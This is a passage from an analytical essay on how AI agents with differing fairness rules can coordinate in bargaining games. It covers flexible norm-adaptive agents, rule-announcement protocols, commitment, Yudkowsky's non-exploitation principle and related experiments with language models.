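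Whether a model plays fairly may also depend on how unequal the players are. In the experiments in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two models chose actions that together set a common price. When their valuations were similar, the models acted alike, although this meant one of them gave up its most profitable action. Once the difference in valuations was large enough, both switched abruptly to selfish play. Models may therefore abandon fairness in asymmetric games, where the disagreement between fairness rules matters most and could lead to a clash.

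Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, gave one agent an explicit ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, by supplying it with documents about it. The agent then negotiated with another for three rounds over scarce hospital resources. They required that the frameworks recommend different allocations, a condition that also distinguishes the running game from a prisoner's dilemma. But the other agent either had no assigned framework or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups, so a utilitarian agent never negotiated with an egalitarian one.

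Chaki and colleagues also found that agents did not consistently follow the framework they had been given. An experiment that told one model to be utilitarian and another to be egalitarian could therefore fail merely because one of them was not following its rule. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that experimenters usually tell the models the payoffs, and sometimes which outcomes count as rewards and punishments. The results therefore show that models can sustain norms, but not which stakes they would act on unprompted.

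Nobody appears to have repeated the tit-for-tat experiment with language models. Doing so would require an asymmetric repeated game and models that reliably reach their assigned target when their partner has the same one. As a control, separate instances with the same rule would first play each other. Instances with different rules would then play each other, with each rule tried in both roles. The researchers would also have to check that each model interpreted the payoffs correctly and could predict its partner's moves. If models with different rules still did worse, poor prediction and ordinary coordination failures would be unlikely causes.

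*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which adapts the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models, may already provide a suitable game. In a small version, two players border the same neutral province and only one can have it. The paper proves that either player can get the province in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and that each prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province. If the players can't settle on one of the two, the outcome is inefficient, as in the running game.

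## Agents that can switch between fairness rules

The utilitarian and inequality-averse agents in the last section never agreed on an outcome because neither could adapt to a partner with a different rule. Stastny and colleagues therefore propose agents that accept more than one rule. An agent that accepts either Bach every time or Stravinsky every time can give way to a partner that insists on one of them, but this also gives the partner a reason to insist.

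### From one norm to several

An ordinary enforcing agent follows a single norm whatever its partner does. The norm specifies how to play, how to test for violations and how to punish them. A *norm-adaptive* agent has at least two norms and a function that selects one after each history of play. The function must select each norm after at least one history, so an agent doesn't qualify by listing norms it would never use.

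This definition leaves open how the agent should pick. Stastny and colleagues built a deliberately simple version called amTFT(W), where "amTFT" is the approximate Markov tit-for-tat method from the last section and W is the set of welfare functions that the agent accepts. It works as follows:

1. **Choose a starting rule.** The agent begins with one welfare function from W, either at random or in order of preference.
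2. **Check for a different rule.** If the partner's play doesn't fit that function, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following another welfare function. If so, it draws again from W.
3. **Punish cheating.** If the partner is cheating instead, the agent punishes it as before.

The second step has to come before the third because the agent would otherwise mistake a different fairness rule for cheating, as the single-rule agents did in the asymmetric Coin Game.

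The agent draws its new rule at random instead of adopting its partner's because, if both agents adopted the other's rule, player 1 would switch to Stravinsky in the same round as player 2 switched to Bach, and they would keep missing each other. Suppose two agents both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian targets, and each redraws with equal probabilities after every missed round. Their draws match half the time, so on average they miss one round before they settle. They are equally likely to settle on (4,1) and (2,2), which gives an expected payoff of (3, 1.5).

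If only one agent is flexible, it also misses one round on average and then settles on whatever its partner insists on.

### How much flexibility helped

In the running example, agents that redrew with equal probabilities came close to the Pareto frontier whenever their sets shared a welfare function, and failed to coordinate only when the sets did not overlap.

The asymmetric Coin Game gave more varied results. This table shows the cross-play scores, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions:

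| First agent accepts | Second accepts utilitarian | Second accepts inequality-averse | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Flexibility helped most in the pairing that had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when only the second agent accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when only the first did. Making both agents flexible did not raise it further, so one flexible agent can be enough.

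Flexibility sometimes lowered the score. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but a utilitarian agent and a flexible one scored only 0.69, although the flexible agent also accepted the utilitarian rule. The agents may have lost time finding a common rule. The Coin Game episodes lasted only 100 steps, so a slow or mistaken switch could take up a noticeable share of the episode.

Stastny and colleagues argue that adding rules to an agent's set leaves both players at least as well off. In the running game, this holds in the long run against a partner with a single rule. If player 1's utilitarian agent also accepts the egalitarian rule, it still gets 4 against a utilitarian partner, and both players get 2 instead of 0 against an egalitarian one. But against a partner that accepts both rules, accepting both lowers player 1's expected payoff from 4 to 3, so player 1's designer risks a loss by making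 its agent flexible.

The overlap condition is also harder to meet than it appears. An agent that accepts all four bargaining rules, each with a disagreement point of (0,0), still doesn't accept the target of an egalitarian agent that measures gains from the minimax values. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a finite list written by the designer, and that some disagreements are about beliefs about the world rather than welfare functions.

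### Recognising the partner's rule

An agent has to recognise its partner's rule before accommodating it. Suppose player 1 plays B in the first round and player 2 plays S. Player 2 may be an egalitarian, or may be following the Nash schedule with Stravinsky first. It may also be an egalitarian who measures gains from the minimax values and so expects Bach in two rounds out of nine. If that schedule puts the two Bach rounds last, player 1 can't distinguish it from constant Stravinsky until the eighth round. Even then, the evidence is unreliable if player 2 began punishing after the first clash, because player 2 also punishes by playing S.

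Player 2 may also be greedy, since Stravinsky every time is both the egalitarian target and player 2's best possible outcome. Likewise, a greedy player 1 would choose Bach every time, just as a utilitarian would. However long they play this game, their choices cannot show whether they are following a fairness rule or being greedy.

Suppose player 1 initially believes that player 2 is egalitarian with probability 60%, greedy with probability 20%, and following the Nash schedule with probability 20%. Two S's in a row rule out the Nash schedule, which raises the probability that player 2 is egalitarian to 75% and the probability that player 2 is greedy to 25%. Further S's would not change these probabilities.

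In a single encounter, player 1 gets 2 by giving way to either type and 0 by refusing, so the motive hardly matters. It matters more to the designers, because if player 1's agent accepts every claim that could be egalitarian, anyone who designs an agent for player 2 can profit by having it make such a claim.

Watching the partner play both roles would help distinguish a sincere egalitarian from a greedy agent. As player 1, the egalitarian would still choose Stravinsky, while the greedy agent would switch to Bach. But an agent that represents one owner may always play the same role, and its designer can pick whichever respectable fairness rule favors that role.

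Inference also requires some understanding of what the partner wants, which agents that negotiate fluently may still lack. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over packages with several issues. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, yet 76.6% of the deals did not include it. The agents wasted slightly less joint value than a random choice among mutually acceptable packages would have, but they did no better than random on the measures that depended on understanding the partner's interests. Agents like these would have trouble working out which outcome a partner's fairness rule selects, since that depends on the partner's payoffs.

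### Learning the partner's strategy during play

An agent could also learn how its partner plays instead of using a list of fairness rules. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyses agents that do this by *posterior sampling with best response*. The agent starts with probabilities for the strategies its partner might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best reply to it over the rest of the game.

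A perfectly rational agent would weigh all the possible strategies together. Kang uses sampling because language models generate their choices partly at random, which makes them poor models of exact maximisers. The sampling costs little once the agent is fairly sure of its partner's strategy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible strategies, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most

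1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with the best reply to its full beliefs. This is the probability that two independent draws would give different strategies. With two equally likely strategies the bound is 0.5, and at 90% to 10% it is 0.18.

Kang proves that if every agent learns to predict the actual course of play and eventually responds almost optimally to its predictions, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays close. The agents need no special training or prior agreement.

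The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach, so they can converge to one without resolving their dispute. For example, two agents that punish each other forever with their minimax mixtures are in an equilibrium of the running game, with payoffs of only (4/3, 2/3).

The result also depends on several assumptions. One excludes a class of games in which learning and optimising can conflict, but the running game is not in that class. Another is that each agent's initial beliefs do not rule out what its partner will actually do. For the sampling method, this means the agent's list of strategies must be finite and include the partner's true one. The evidence must also eventually identify that strategy, or others that call for the same replies.

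Suppose player 1 always plays B and player 2 always plays S. Each could soon predict the other perfectly and would gain by giving in, but neither does. The theorem does not apply to them because it requires agents to respond to what they learn. If only one player insists and the other learns by Kang's method, the learner soon gives way. Such a learner accommodates any fixed schedule, however unfair, so it is even more flexible than amTFT(W).

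**Two agents that insist for a while.** An agent can also insist because it expects its partner to give in, and this can be a best reply to its beliefs. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2 will never yield, and that otherwise player 2 yields with probability 1/2 in each round. For simplicity, suppose player 1 also believes that it can secure 2 a round from now on by giving in itself. Let y be the probability that player 2 yields in the current round. At a discount factor of 0.96, insisting for one more round is worthwhile if

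4y + 0.96 × 2 × (1 − y) ≥ 2, so y must be at least about 0.038.

Each clash makes it more likely that player 2 is the stubborn type. After six clashes, y is about 0.062, and after seven it is about 0.033, so player 1 yields in round 8. If player 2 has the same beliefs about player 1, it also yields in round 8, because its calculation is the same with every payoff halved. They fail to coordinate again, this time with player 1 choosing Stravinsky and player 2 choosing Bach. Each may then conclude that the other has yielded and go back to insisting. Agents that learn in the same way can therefore keep failing to coordinate unless some randomness breaks the symmetry between them.

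### What the Battle of the Sexes test found

Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, in a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (10,7) and (7,10). The copies could not communicate. Kang ran 20 games of at least 200 rounds each. In every round, each copy named the strategy its partner seemed to be following, and a program then simulated possible replies and chose the best one.

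In rounds 190 to 200, the two copies always chose the same option. So did copies that chose their moves directly with their reasoning switched off, and copies that first predicted the partner's next move, as in Akata and colleagues' prompt. Two copies of the same model evidently had little trouble reaching an equilibrium in this game.

The methods differed when the prompt named one cooperative pattern and told each copy to strongly expect its partner to follow it. The agents that used posterior sampling followed the pattern in 100% of the late rounds, and the other two kinds followed it in none of them. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy rewards, the rate was 78.6% for posterior sampling and 0% for the other two.

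This is good evidence that the method can keep two agents on a shared target, but the prompt supplied that target. A closer test of normative disagreement, which Kang did not run, would name a different pattern in each copy's prompt.

Such a test would also depend on the list of strategies. For this game, Kang verifies the assumptions with a list of eight fixed schedules, such as always choosing one option, alternating, or repeating a cycle of three or four rounds. Four rounds are enough to tell all eight apart. None of them reacts to the other player's moves, so the list contains no enforcing agents or learners. Two learners adjusting to each other could easily produce a sequence such as Stravinsky, Bach, Bach (Bach is the option that player 1 prefers), which fits none of the eight. The proof would then not cover them, although the program would still choose a move.

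### Announcing the acceptable rules

Agents that can communicate can tell each other which rules they accept instead of inferring them from moves. In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol in which each agent announces the set of welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the protocol draws one of the shared functions at random and both agents play the corresponding strategies. Otherwise, each agent plays a default strategy.

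They applied the protocol to the running game with the utilitarian and inequality-averse functions. Player 1's default is its utilitarian strategy and player 2's is its inequality-averse one, which are the strategies that each prefers. The payoffs were:

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts utilitarian | Player 2 accepts inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
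| Inequality-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A player that accepts both functions is *robust* in the sense that it never ends up with (0,0), whatever the other player announces. If both players accept both functions, they get the even compromise of (3, 1.5).

But the compromise is not an equilibrium. If player 2 accepts both functions, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian one. If player 1 accepts both, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only the inequality-averse one. Flexible agents are therefore *exploitable*, since a partner gains by demanding more than the even compromise they offer.

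The table has four equilibria in which neither player randomises, and each gives payoffs of (4,1) or (2,2). Player 1 is flexible in only one of them, where player 2 insists on the inequality-averse rule and player 1 gets 2. Player 2 is also flexible in only one, where it gets 1. In these equilibria, then, a flexible agent gets the payoff of the least favourable rule on its list.

Stastny and colleagues make this argument more generally. If a strategy reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome with partners that follow different rules, its partner can choose among those outcomes, and a self-interested partner will choose the one it likes best. The strategy therefore can't be in equilibrium with a partner that accepts an outcome it likes less. Better communication doesn't remove the problem, because the partner still has an incentive to choose its favorite outcome.

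The same protocol works well when the players' interests coincide. If both get 1 for matching on A or on B, an agent that announces both options always gets 1 and has no reason to announce only one. Announcing both options lowers an agent's payoff only when the players prefer different outcomes.

### How often bargaining fails

Player 1 has no reason to accept only the inequality-averse rule, because accepting both never gives it less and sometimes gives it more. Player 2 has no reason to accept only the utilitarian rule, for the same reason. That leaves each player with two sensible choices, to insist on its favourite or to accept both:

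| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a version of the game of chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm if the other will yield, but both do worst if neither yields.

There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let q be the probability that player 2 insists. Player 1 gets 4(1 − q) by insisting and 2q + 3(1 − q) by accepting both. These are equal when

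4 − 4q = 3 − q, so q = 1/3.

If player 1 insists with probability p, player 2 gets 2(1 − p) by insisting and p + 1.5(1 − p) by accepting both. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, so both players insist a third of the time and clash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The expected payoffs are 8/3 for player 1 and 4/3 for player 2, so each loses a ninth of what the compromise would have given it. These payoffs are still twice what each player gets in the mixed equilibrium of a single round without announcements, where the players fail to coordinate five times in nine. Announcements help a lot, but some risk of failure remains even though both agents understand the protocol perfectly and know each other's payoffs.

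Player 1 gains one unit by insisting against a flexible partner but loses two against an insistent one, so insisting raises its expected payoff only if fewer than a third of its partners insist. The same threshold applies to player 2. Designers who expect mostly flexible partners therefore have a reason to build insistent agents, which makes flexible partners rarer.

People who deal with language models may respond in the same way. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people consistently proposed fair trades to one another without any explicit incentive. The paper suggests that people may rationally bargain harder once they realise they are facing a language model that concedes readily. This prediction fits the incentives in the table, but the experiment didn't test it.

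Players can disagree even about the random draw between shared rules. Stastny and colleagues' protocol gives each shared rule the same chance, but player 1 would prefer to draw the utilitarian rule more often. Drawing it three times in four would give expected payoffs of (3.5, 1.25). The draw can also leave both players worse off than necessary. Suppose the city had a third concert where a meeting was worth (3.2, 1.7). The utilitarian rule would still select (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule (2, 2), so an even draw would still give expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), less for both players than the third concert.

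### Commitment and the demand game

An agent that accepts only one rule has in effect committed to it. Stastny and colleagues begin their draft with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A board of directors authorises an agent to buy a house for $16,000 and no more, and the board can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins, because the seller can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller is already committed to a price of $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would have preferred some price in between.

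The buyer gains from having less freedom, and the same is true in the running game. If player 1 can show that its agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and that nobody can change the agent, player 2's best response is to accept that rule and get 1 instead of 0. If player 2 commits first, both players get 2.

A trained agent can serve as a commitment device because its designer may be unable to change it once it is in use. But a commitment helps only if the other side learns of it in time. Two designers who work separately may both commit before either knows what the other has done, and then their agents clash. If player 2's designer can test player 1's agent before finishing its own, it will build an agent that insists if player 1's agent is flexible and complies if player 1's agent insists. Releasing an agent first therefore helps a designer whose agent insists but hurts one whose agent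 is flexible.

Adding a compromise rule to the list changes the incentives. Suppose the agents can also announce the Nash rule, which selects (3, 1.5). Player 1 accepts the utilitarian and Nash rules, and player 2 accepts the Nash and egalitarian rules. Only the Nash rule is in both sets, so they get (3, 1.5). Neither can gain by changing its set. If player 1 drops the Nash rule, the sets no longer overlap and it gets nothing. If it adds the egalitarian rule, its expected payoff falls to 2.5. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

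The compromise is now an equilibrium because each agent rejects the rule that is worst for it. An agent that accepted all three rules could again be exploited. But the longer list does not guarantee the compromise. If player 2 accepts only the egalitarian rule, player 1 does best to accept it too, giving an equilibrium at (2,2). If player 1 accepts only the utilitarian rule, they can end up in an equilibrium at (4,1).

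Each set of acceptable rules therefore works like a demand for a minimum payoff. Player 1 demands at least 3 by accepting only the utilitarian and Nash rules, and player 2 demands at least 1.5 by accepting only the Nash and egalitarian rules. With a long enough list of rules, the announcements come close to a Nash demand game like the one that Affonso gave language models, except that demands of x and y are compatible here when x + 2y is at most 6. Player 1's best demand is 3 if player 2 demands 1.5, and 2.4 if player 2 demands 1.8. Every point on the edge between (2,2) and (4,1) is an equilibrium of this demand game. The players therefore still have to bargain over the same outcomes when they choose which rules to accept.

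## Accepting less than a fair share without rewarding greed

An agent that insists on one idea of fairness may end up with nothing, but if it accepts several, its partner can choose the one that suits the partner best. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent should accept an outcome it considers unfair only if its partner also does worse than under the outcome the agent considers fair. The partner then gains nothing by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness, but two agents that honestly disagree can still cooperate.

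### A four-round example

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, used a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperation by both players in every round gives (12,12), and defection by both gives (8,8). The agents can read each other's source code, so each knows what the other will accept and can rely on it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed that programs that read each other's source code can cooperate without being exact copies, and without ever cooperating with a program that defects.

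Suppose player 1 considers (12,12) fair, but player 2 will cooperate in only three of the four rounds. If player 1 cooperates in all four, the result is (9,14). Player 1 would still get more than 8, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse. If it accepted, every partner that could read its code would offer it only this bargain.

Now suppose player 2 sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. If player 1 accepts that, player 2 gets 13 instead of 12 because its idea of fairness is more favourable to itself, which gives other agents a reason to adopt such ideas. But player 1 can safely accept (10,11). Player 2 then gets less than the 12 it would have had under player 1's idea, and player 1 gets less than the 11 it would have had under player 2's. Neither has profited from the disagreement, and both do better than (8,8). (The numbers are only illustrative. If player 1 gets 11 in this game, player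 2 can get at most 12⅔.)

### A list of descending offers

Each agent could list the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's example is (100,100), (98,99), (96,98), where the agent's own payoff comes first. The partner makes a similar list from its own starting point, and the two should be able to meet somewhere in between unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart. An agent can end its list if the outcomes become too lopsided and fall back on what it would get without an agreement.

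Each entry on the list must give the partner less than the one before. If the second entry were (98,101), a partner that knew the list would reject the first entry to get the extra unit. With (98,99), it would lose a unit by rejecting the first entry. The agent's own loss of two units doesn't matter, because the purpose of the list is to remove the partner's reason to hold out. For the same reason, the agent should not write a more generous list for partners that claim to deserve more.

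### Giving each player what the other thinks it deserves

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's post with a version that wastes as little as possible. Each player gets the payoff that the *other* player considers fair for it. In the running game, player 1's agent uses the Nash rule, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1.5, and player 2's agent uses the egalitarian rule, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2. The outcome is (2, 1.5), the upper bound for this clash. The players can reach it with the six-round pattern described earlier.

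Neither player can gain by exaggerating its fair share, because its idea of fairness affects only its partner's payoff. If player 1 switches to the utilitarian rule, which gives player 2 only 1, the outcome becomes (2,1) and player 1 is no better off.

Armstrong's formula needs an amendment for generous agents. If player 1's agent is egalitarian and player 2's uses the Nash rule, the formula gives (3, 2), which is not feasible. Armstrong also describes his solution as the best outcome that is no better for either player than either of the two fair outcomes. That outcome is again (2, 1.5), which wastes payoff needlessly because both agents would accept any outcome on the Pareto-optimal edge between their targets.

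### Why the partner needs something to lose

Under Armstrong's solution, player 1 neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. One commenter objected that this leaves each player free to hurt the other. The commenter imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff first and, among outcomes equally good for them, choose the one that is worst for their partner. A pirate in player 1's place would claim that Bach every time is fair, to lower player 2's payoff from 1.5 to 1. A player could also threaten to do this unless its partner made concessions. Even without malice, an indifferent agent's choice could depend on an error or noise.

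A small penalty solves this. Suppose that for every unit player 1 falls short of its fair payoff, its agent requires player 2 to fall short of *its* payoff under the same target by a further c units, and that player 2's agent does the same in reverse. The agents then accept outcomes that satisfy

y ≤ 1.5 − c(3 − x) and x ≤ 2 − c(2 − y).

The best outcome that satisfies both conditions depends on c:

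| Penalty rate c | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong's solution) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

At a rate of 0.1, a pirate that claims Bach every time lowers player 2's payoff from 1.39 to 0.79, but its own payoff also falls from 1.94 to 1.88, which is enough to deter an agent that puts its own payoff first. At a rate of 0.5, the players get only their minimax values, as they would by punishing each other forever, so a harsh penalty can eliminate all the gains that the compromise was meant to protect.

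Another commenter pointed out that each player does better the milder its own penalty is. Two agents that chose their penalties this way would end up very close to Armstrong's solution.

A very mild penalty may not deter a partner from insisting on its preferred target when some agents give in easily. Suppose a few of the agents in player 1's role accept either the Nash or the egalitarian target, like the flexible agents in the last section, and the rest use the penalty. Player 2 gains 0.5 by insisting on the egalitarian target against a flexible agent. Against the others, it loses 0.11 at a penalty rate of 0.1, and 0.01 at a rate of 0.01. Player 2 therefore benefits from insisting if more than about 18% of the agents are flexible at the higher rate, or more than about 2% at the lower one. A designer who expects many similar agents to be flexible needs a steeper penalty, which wastes more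 when the agent meets a partner that honestly disagrees.

### Sets of outcomes that nobody considers exploitative

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2017) turned Yudkowsky's principle into a general procedure. Each player specifies a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The procedure then takes the outcomes in every player's set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

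This works only if the sets have an outcome in common, so the procedure restricts the sets that players may specify. An outcome r consists of each player's probabilities of taking its various actions, and rᵢ is player i's part of it. The player must be able to describe its fair set with a function fᵢ, which takes any outcome and returns the choices of rᵢ that the player would find acceptable there. The fair set then contains exactly the outcomes where rᵢ is in fᵢ(r). The function must also meet three conditions:

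- It always returns at least one choice.
- Any mixture of two acceptable choices is acceptable too.
- Acceptable choices do not suddenly become unacceptable in the limit. If a series of outcomes approaches r, and a series of choices acceptable at those outcomes approaches some choice, that choice is acceptable at r.

Whatever the others do, a player with such a function has some way to act without being exploited by its own standard.

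The players' functions combine into one that takes an outcome and returns every outcome in which all players make acceptable choices. Under the three conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that, for some outcome r, the outcomes this function returns when given r include r. Each player's part of r is then acceptable to that player, so r is in every fair set.

In one of the paper's examples, two players cooperate with probabilities p and q in a prisoner's dilemma, for payoffs of 2q − p and 2p − q. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each thinks that it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while its partner always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and its partner 0.8. Each also applies a penalty rate of 0.1. With payoffs U₁ and U₂, player 1's condition is

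0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁), which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both is p = q = 23/30, so each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8, as in Armstrong's solution. Because each player asked for a little more than an equal share, each gets almost a quarter less than full cooperation would have given them.

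Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* that this approach turns fair division from a task for the group into one for each player alone. That suits designers who work separately, since each can write a fair set without consulting the other. But the theorem guarantees only a common outcome, which may be terrible. In the running game, "player 1 always plays B" and "player 2 always plays S" are both permissible fair sets. Their only common outcome is that the players never meet.

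### Refusing unfair offers at random

An agent can also apply the principle by refusing some unfair offers at random. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Once the offer is made, refusing it only loses the responder money, so the textbook responder accepts even $1, and a proposer who expects this will offer $1.

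*Ultimatum Game* (2016), a wiki page on decision theory, describes Yudkowsky's alternative. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4, leaving $6 for the proposer. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. If that probability is 83%, the proposer expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would have kept by offering $5. The responder expects $3.32, whereas both would get nothing if it always refused such offers. More generally, the responder accepts an offer of k dollars, for k below 5, with a probability just under 5/(10 − k), and the gap below that value widens slightly as offers get worse.

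People refuse low offers more often than this. The table compares the rule with acceptance rates from one experiment that the page cites:

| Offer | Limit under the rule | People who accepted | What a proposer facing people expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

This harshness may make sense if some responders accept low offers more readily than others. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, so a proposer who offers it expects $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it 90% of the time, offering everyone $3 earns the proposer more on average than the $5 from an even split. People are also much more likely to accept $2 when they know that the proposer could not have offered more. The rule would also recommend accepting in that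 case, because there is no greed to discourage.

A comment on Yudkowsky's original post had already suggested random acceptance for the four-round prisoner's dilemma. If player 1 accepts (11,13) with probability 80%, and the players otherwise get (8,8), their expected payoffs are (10.4, 12). Player 2 is then indifferent between its own idea of fairness and player 1's, so player 1 should accept slightly less often. Both players still do better than under the (10,11) compromise.

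In the running game, suppose player 2 insists on Stravinsky every time. Player 1 thinks player 2 deserves 1.5, so player 1 should go to Stravinsky in just under three rounds out of four. Each player then averages just under 1.5. Player 1 would get 0 by never giving in and 2 by always giving in, so it gives up about half a unit per round to discourage partners from insisting.

### What the agents have to know and believe

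Unlike the egalitarian rule, Yudkowsky's principle compares the partner's payoff only with what the same partner would have got under a different outcome, so changing the units doesn't affect it. But player 1 still has to know how much a refusal reduces its partner's payoff. If player 2 can spend a missed evening with someone else and get 0.5, it still averages 1.625 when player 1 refuses one round in four. That is more than player 1 meant to allow, so player 2 still gains by insisting. Yudkowsky similarly warns that filling only half of a buyer's order at an unfairly low price doesn't punish the buyer if they can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

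Lying about payoffs is harder to deter, because it can change what the other agent considers fair in the first place. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule select almost any outcome that both players prefer to disagreement. The player does this by claiming that every other outcome would be worse for it than no deal. If both players lie this way, they usually end up without a deal. Randomly refusing unfair offers doesn't protect an agent that has been tricked into thinking the offer is fair.

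The policy also has to be credible, and the partner's designer has to know about it before the partner commits to an offer. The blog post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use it at work. Before a performance review, an employee told their boss that they would stay with probability 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll, although the employee had offered a cryptographic method that would have made the draw checkable. A reader pointed out that a partner can commit to a low offer before hearing of the policy. Refusing that offer cannot change it and only costs the responder money.

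Yudkowsky would treat such commitments like any other unfair demand, provided that somebody designed the agent that makes them. A proposer facing a robot that rejects anything below $9 should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%. The robot's designer then expects at most $4.95, which is less than a robot that accepts $5 would earn. I find this convincing when future designers will learn what happened to the robot, but in a single encounter that nobody else sees, the policy only loses the proposer money.

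Finally, each agent needs a starting idea of fairness. Yudkowsky assumes one and calls it "magical". *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived his solution from a formal theory of rational choice. The method works with any idea of fairness that both designers share, since neither then gains by asking for more, but it provides no way to choose one.

Language models would not reliably agree on what share is fair. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for stakes from $10 to $10,000. The minimum share that models would accept as responders averaged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 47% for a small Mistral model. Their average offers as proposers ranged from 7.5% to 68%. Even a single model could be inconsistent. When the stake was $10 and the responder was another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when playing for itself but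 advised a human proposer to offer only about 20%. Most of these models are small and some are old, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

The further apart the agents' starting ideas of a fair split are, the more value they lose. A responder that considers half of $10 fair would accept GPT-5 mini's average offer of 75 cents about 54% of the time, and the pair would lose the whole $10 the other 46% of the time. With a $4 offer, they would lose only about 17% of the money on average.

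### Turning the principle into a repeated-game strategy

In a repeated game, player 1 does not have to prove that it rolled a die, because player 2 can count how often player 1 refuses. Player 1 could even refuse on a fixed schedule, such as every fourth round, with an occasional extra refusal to keep player 2's average just below 1.5.

But if player 1 judges each round separately, player 2 can profit from greed. Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game may make a second offer if the first is refused. It can first offer $1, which the responder accepts about 5/9 of the time, and then offer a fair $5 if that fails. Its expected payoff is 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 ≈ $7.22, far more than its fair share of $5. In a repeated game, every round is another chance to make an offer. Player 1's agent should therefore keep a running total of player 2's payoffs, much as the tit-for-tat agents track their partner's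 gains from cheating, and refuse whenever the next meeting would push player 2's average above the limit.

In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) present LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), a learning algorithm that works partly this way. LAFF first tries to learn the best reply to its partner. If its average payoff remains too far below its standard of fairness, it stops adapting, plays its part of the egalitarian target, and punishes departures just long enough to make them unprofitable. They prove that if LAFF can enforce that target, then with high probability a partner with limited memory cannot exploit LAFF to earn more than the partner's own egalitarian payoff in the long run.

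LAFF measures gains from the minimax values, so its target in the running game is about (2.44, 1.78), which the players reach by choosing Bach in two rounds out of nine. Against a player 2 that always plays S, LAFF would keep to that schedule, and the two would coordinate only in the other seven rounds. Both would average 14/9 ≈ 1.56, less than either would get under LAFF's target. That fits Yudkowsky's principle, but LAFF has no list of further offers for a partner that honestly disagrees about what is fair.

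Two agents that both want to compromise must also choose the same rounds in which to do it. The pattern that gives (2, 1.5) includes one round in which the players deliberately fail to coordinate, and an agent that checks moves against a schedule could mistake that for a violation. If each agent instead picks its own rounds to refuse, they will probably fail to coordinate more often than necessary.

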